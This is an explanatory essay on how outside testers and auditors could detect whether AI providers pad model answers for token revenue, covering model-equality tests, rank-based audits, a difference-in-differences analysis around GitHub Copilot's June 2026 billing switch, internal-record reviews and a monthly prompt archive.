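Outsiders can test whether a host serves the published model without seeing its machines. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the host and from their own copy of the model. They then count how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the models are identical, answers from the two sources should match each other as often as answers from a single source do. The test statistic is

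average matches within host + average matches within copy − 2 × average matches between them

Suppose two answers from the host match in 12 positions on average, two from the copy also match in 12, and an answer from the host matches one from the copy in 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could produce a 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

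With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected 77% of altered models in simulations. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's released weights. With a 5% false alarm rate, one would expect only one or two false alarms.

Testers should report results for all hosts, including those that fail such a test. A hidden instruction to write more also changes the distribution of answers, so dropping the failing hosts before comparing lengths could remove the ones that inflate their output. Testers should then investigate why the failing hosts differ. For example, they could run their own copy of the model at three-bit and four-bit precision and see whether either version reproduces a suspicious host's lengths and errors.

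*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The tester draws many answers from a trusted copy of the model and finds where the host's answer ranks among them. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

A tester could apply the same idea to length alone by taking 100 prompts and, for each one, ranking the host's answer by length among 99 answers from the trusted copy. An honest host should average about the 50th percentile, with a standard error of 2.9 points. A host would be unlikely to average the 60th by chance.

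Testing 15 hosts also creates 15 opportunities for a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by 15, which raises the number of prompts needed to detect a 5% difference from 820 to about 1,500.

Outsiders can already measure padding for one open-weight model across hosts with different billing, but no published study seems to have done so. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-4o, whose weights are private, and found that one reseller returned 82% more output than the official service. The audit by Chen and colleagues needs no reference copy of the model, but it only detects signs of lengthening and doesn't measure padding.

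Comparing a lab's own plans is harder because its chat app and metered developer service may run the same weights with different system prompts, tools and reasoning effort. If the lab publishes the app's system prompt, a tester can copy it into the developer service and match the reasoning effort. If the app's answers were still shorter, the likely reason would be an undisclosed setting, though the lab might have chosen it to make the app faster.

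### Before and after a change in billing

A product that switches from flat to metered billing offers a more direct test of the incentive. The test needs a comparison group whose billing stays the same, because the model may change at the same time. OpenRouter's study of customers who moved to Opus 4.7 had no unchanged group, and those customers changed their model and tokenizer, not their billing method.

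The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a similar product that kept its old billing. Suppose the average surplus, in characters per answer, is:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product that moves to token billing | 400 | 460 | +60 |
| Product that keeps flat billing | 380 | 410 | +30 |
| Difference in changes | | | +30 |

Padding in the first product rose by 60 characters, or 15%. Where billing stayed the same, it rose by 30 characters, or 7.9%. The estimated effect of the new billing is therefore 30 characters, or an increase of about 6.6% when calculated as a ratio (1.15 / 1.079).

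This estimate assumes that padding in both products would have changed by the same amount without the new billing. Researchers can check this assumption with data from earlier months. If padding had already been growing by 10 characters a month more in the first product than in the second, and the two measurements were three months apart, the earlier trend would explain the entire 30-character difference.

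The comparison also needs more data, because it subtracts one noisy change from another. If the change in log length has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each product and the two vary independently, detecting a 5% effect takes about 1,650 prompts, twice as many as before.

#### GitHub Copilot's switch to tokens

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, made such a switch on 1 June 2026. Under the old system, each request used one unit of a monthly allowance, multiplied by a factor for more powerful models. A request that used more tokens therefore reduced Copilot's margins, as Willison pointed out. GitHub (2026) replaced these units with credits, which users spend on every input, cached and output token. It said that a quick question and an hours-long coding session could previously cost the user the same amount, and that it could no longer absorb the cost.

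According to GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing (legacy)*, people with annual Pro or Pro+ plans could stay on request-based billing until those plans ended. Researchers could therefore compare them with people using the same product under the new billing. If a lab released a wordier version of one of the models, both groups would get it, so it wouldn't distort the comparison.

The groups still differ in several ways. Annual subscribers could switch to a monthly plan or cancel for a partial refund, so those who stayed may have benefited most from the old system. GitHub also raised the model multipliers for annual subscribers only, which gave them a reason to fit more work into each request. On the new billing, customers who ran out of credits could no longer fall back to a cheaper model. Business customers got extra credits from June through August.

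GitHub also changed the limits on individual plans the week before it announced the switch, and it let customers preview their new bills in early May, when some may have started economising. A clean "before" period would have to end before both changes.

Scripted tasks avoid many of these problems. A tester with one annual and one monthly account could give the same model the same programming tasks through both, at the same time and with the same settings, so customers' habits wouldn't affect the comparison. Outsiders can still do this while the remaining annual plans last, but without answers from before June, they can't tell whether a difference between the accounts is new.

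The switch may also have given GitHub less reason to pad responses than it first appears. Copilot Pro costs $10 a month and includes $10 of credits, so, as with other plans that have limits, padding raises revenue only when customers run out and buy more or upgrade. Any deliberate lengthening should therefore be most visible among heavy users. Tests on an account that rarely uses its allowance might miss it if GitHub treated light and heavy users differently.

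#### Few clean cases

Complete switches from flat to metered billing seem to be rare. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, looked at archived pricing pages for 39 AI companies at four points between 2023 and 2026. Only seven had readable prices at all four points. Of those, only Gamma, which makes presentation software, changed its type of pricing, from a flat fee per user to a subscription with a usage limit. Other companies may have changed between these dates or in ways their pricing pages didn't show.

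Many products also combine a fixed fee with usage charges. In September 2026, 16 of the 29 AI products with public prices in Gupta's main sample were subscriptions with a usage limit. Classifying products is also difficult. A second person who classified a sample of 11 products agreed with the first on eight. Researchers should work out what the seller earns from one more token, both for a typical customer and for one who has reached the limit, instead of sorting products into flat and metered.

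The outcome should be the length of the model's answers, not how quickly customers use up their allowance, because a company can change how it counts usage. According to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2 and also put ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex under one shared allowance. Customers could reach their limits up to 40% faster, but that doesn't mean the model writes 40% more. Customers also complained that they couldn't see how OpenAI calculated their usage. Someone who had saved ChatGPT's answers to a fixed set of prompts in November could run the same prompts again now and measure the length of the new answers, using GPT-6.2 on OpenAI's metered developer service for comparison.

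### What internal records could settle

The most useful documents would be rater instructions and their revisions, reward formulas, the results of experiments on shorter output, and the criteria for releasing a model. An investigator would look in these for references to token revenue and for cases where it changed a decision.

The clearest evidence of deliberate lengthening would be a choice between two versions of equal quality. Suppose one averages 300 tokens per answer and the other 360, and the release notes give higher revenue as the reason for choosing the second. Revenue could also enter through a formula, such as

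release score = quality + w × revenue per customer

If w is greater than zero, the wordier version wins a tie on metered plans even if nobody at the meeting mentions length.

Revenue could have a similar effect through a rule meant only to prevent accidents. Many companies hold back any change that lowers an important business figure by more than a set amount. Suppose a lab requires extra approval for any change that cuts revenue by more than 2%. A fix that shortens answers from 360 tokens to 300 cuts output revenue by 17% if customers ask the same number of questions. This would trigger the rule on a metered plan but not on a flat one. The lab would then correct padding more slowly where padding earns money, even though nobody decided to pad answers.

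To test for tolerance, an investigator could list every known fix that shortened output with no measurable loss of quality, then see which ones the lab adopted. Suppose it adopted nine out of ten for subscription products and four out of ten for metered ones. The difference is large, but with so few cases Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The investigator would also need to check the lab's reasons for each decision. Metered customers are often developers whose software depends on a stable output format, so a lab might withhold a fix to avoid breaking that software.

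Companies that sell tokens normally forecast token revenue, so finding a forecast in their records doesn't show that it influenced training. A lack of documents doesn't prove much either, since people can make decisions in conversation or describe a commercial goal as "engagement" or "thoroughness". Interviews with the people who ran the experiments would help, especially if several of them independently remembered the same reason.

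A lab could do this review itself or give an independent auditor access to the documents. Regulators and courts may be able to demand them. Outsiders can't do the review without the documents, and no lab seems to have published one.

### Collecting answers before prices change

Outsiders are most likely to miss the measurement from before a billing change, because they often learn of the change only when it happens. They could avoid this by sending the same prompts to a range of metered and subscription products every month and saving the full answers, model version, settings and reported token counts.

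At $25 per million tokens, 400-token answers to 1,650 prompts would cost about $16.50 a month for each metered product. Subscription products would take more work, since collectors might have to spread the prompts over several days to stay within usage limits, and some providers restrict automated use. The prompts should be ordinary enough that a provider couldn't easily recognise the test, and the collectors should keep some private so that labs can't train on them.

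Such an archive would also record how padding changes when prices stay the same. If padding in metered and subscription products usually diverged by 5% from one quarter to the next, a 6.6% rise after a billing change would be unremarkable, but if the two normally stayed within 1% of each other, the company would need to explain the rise.
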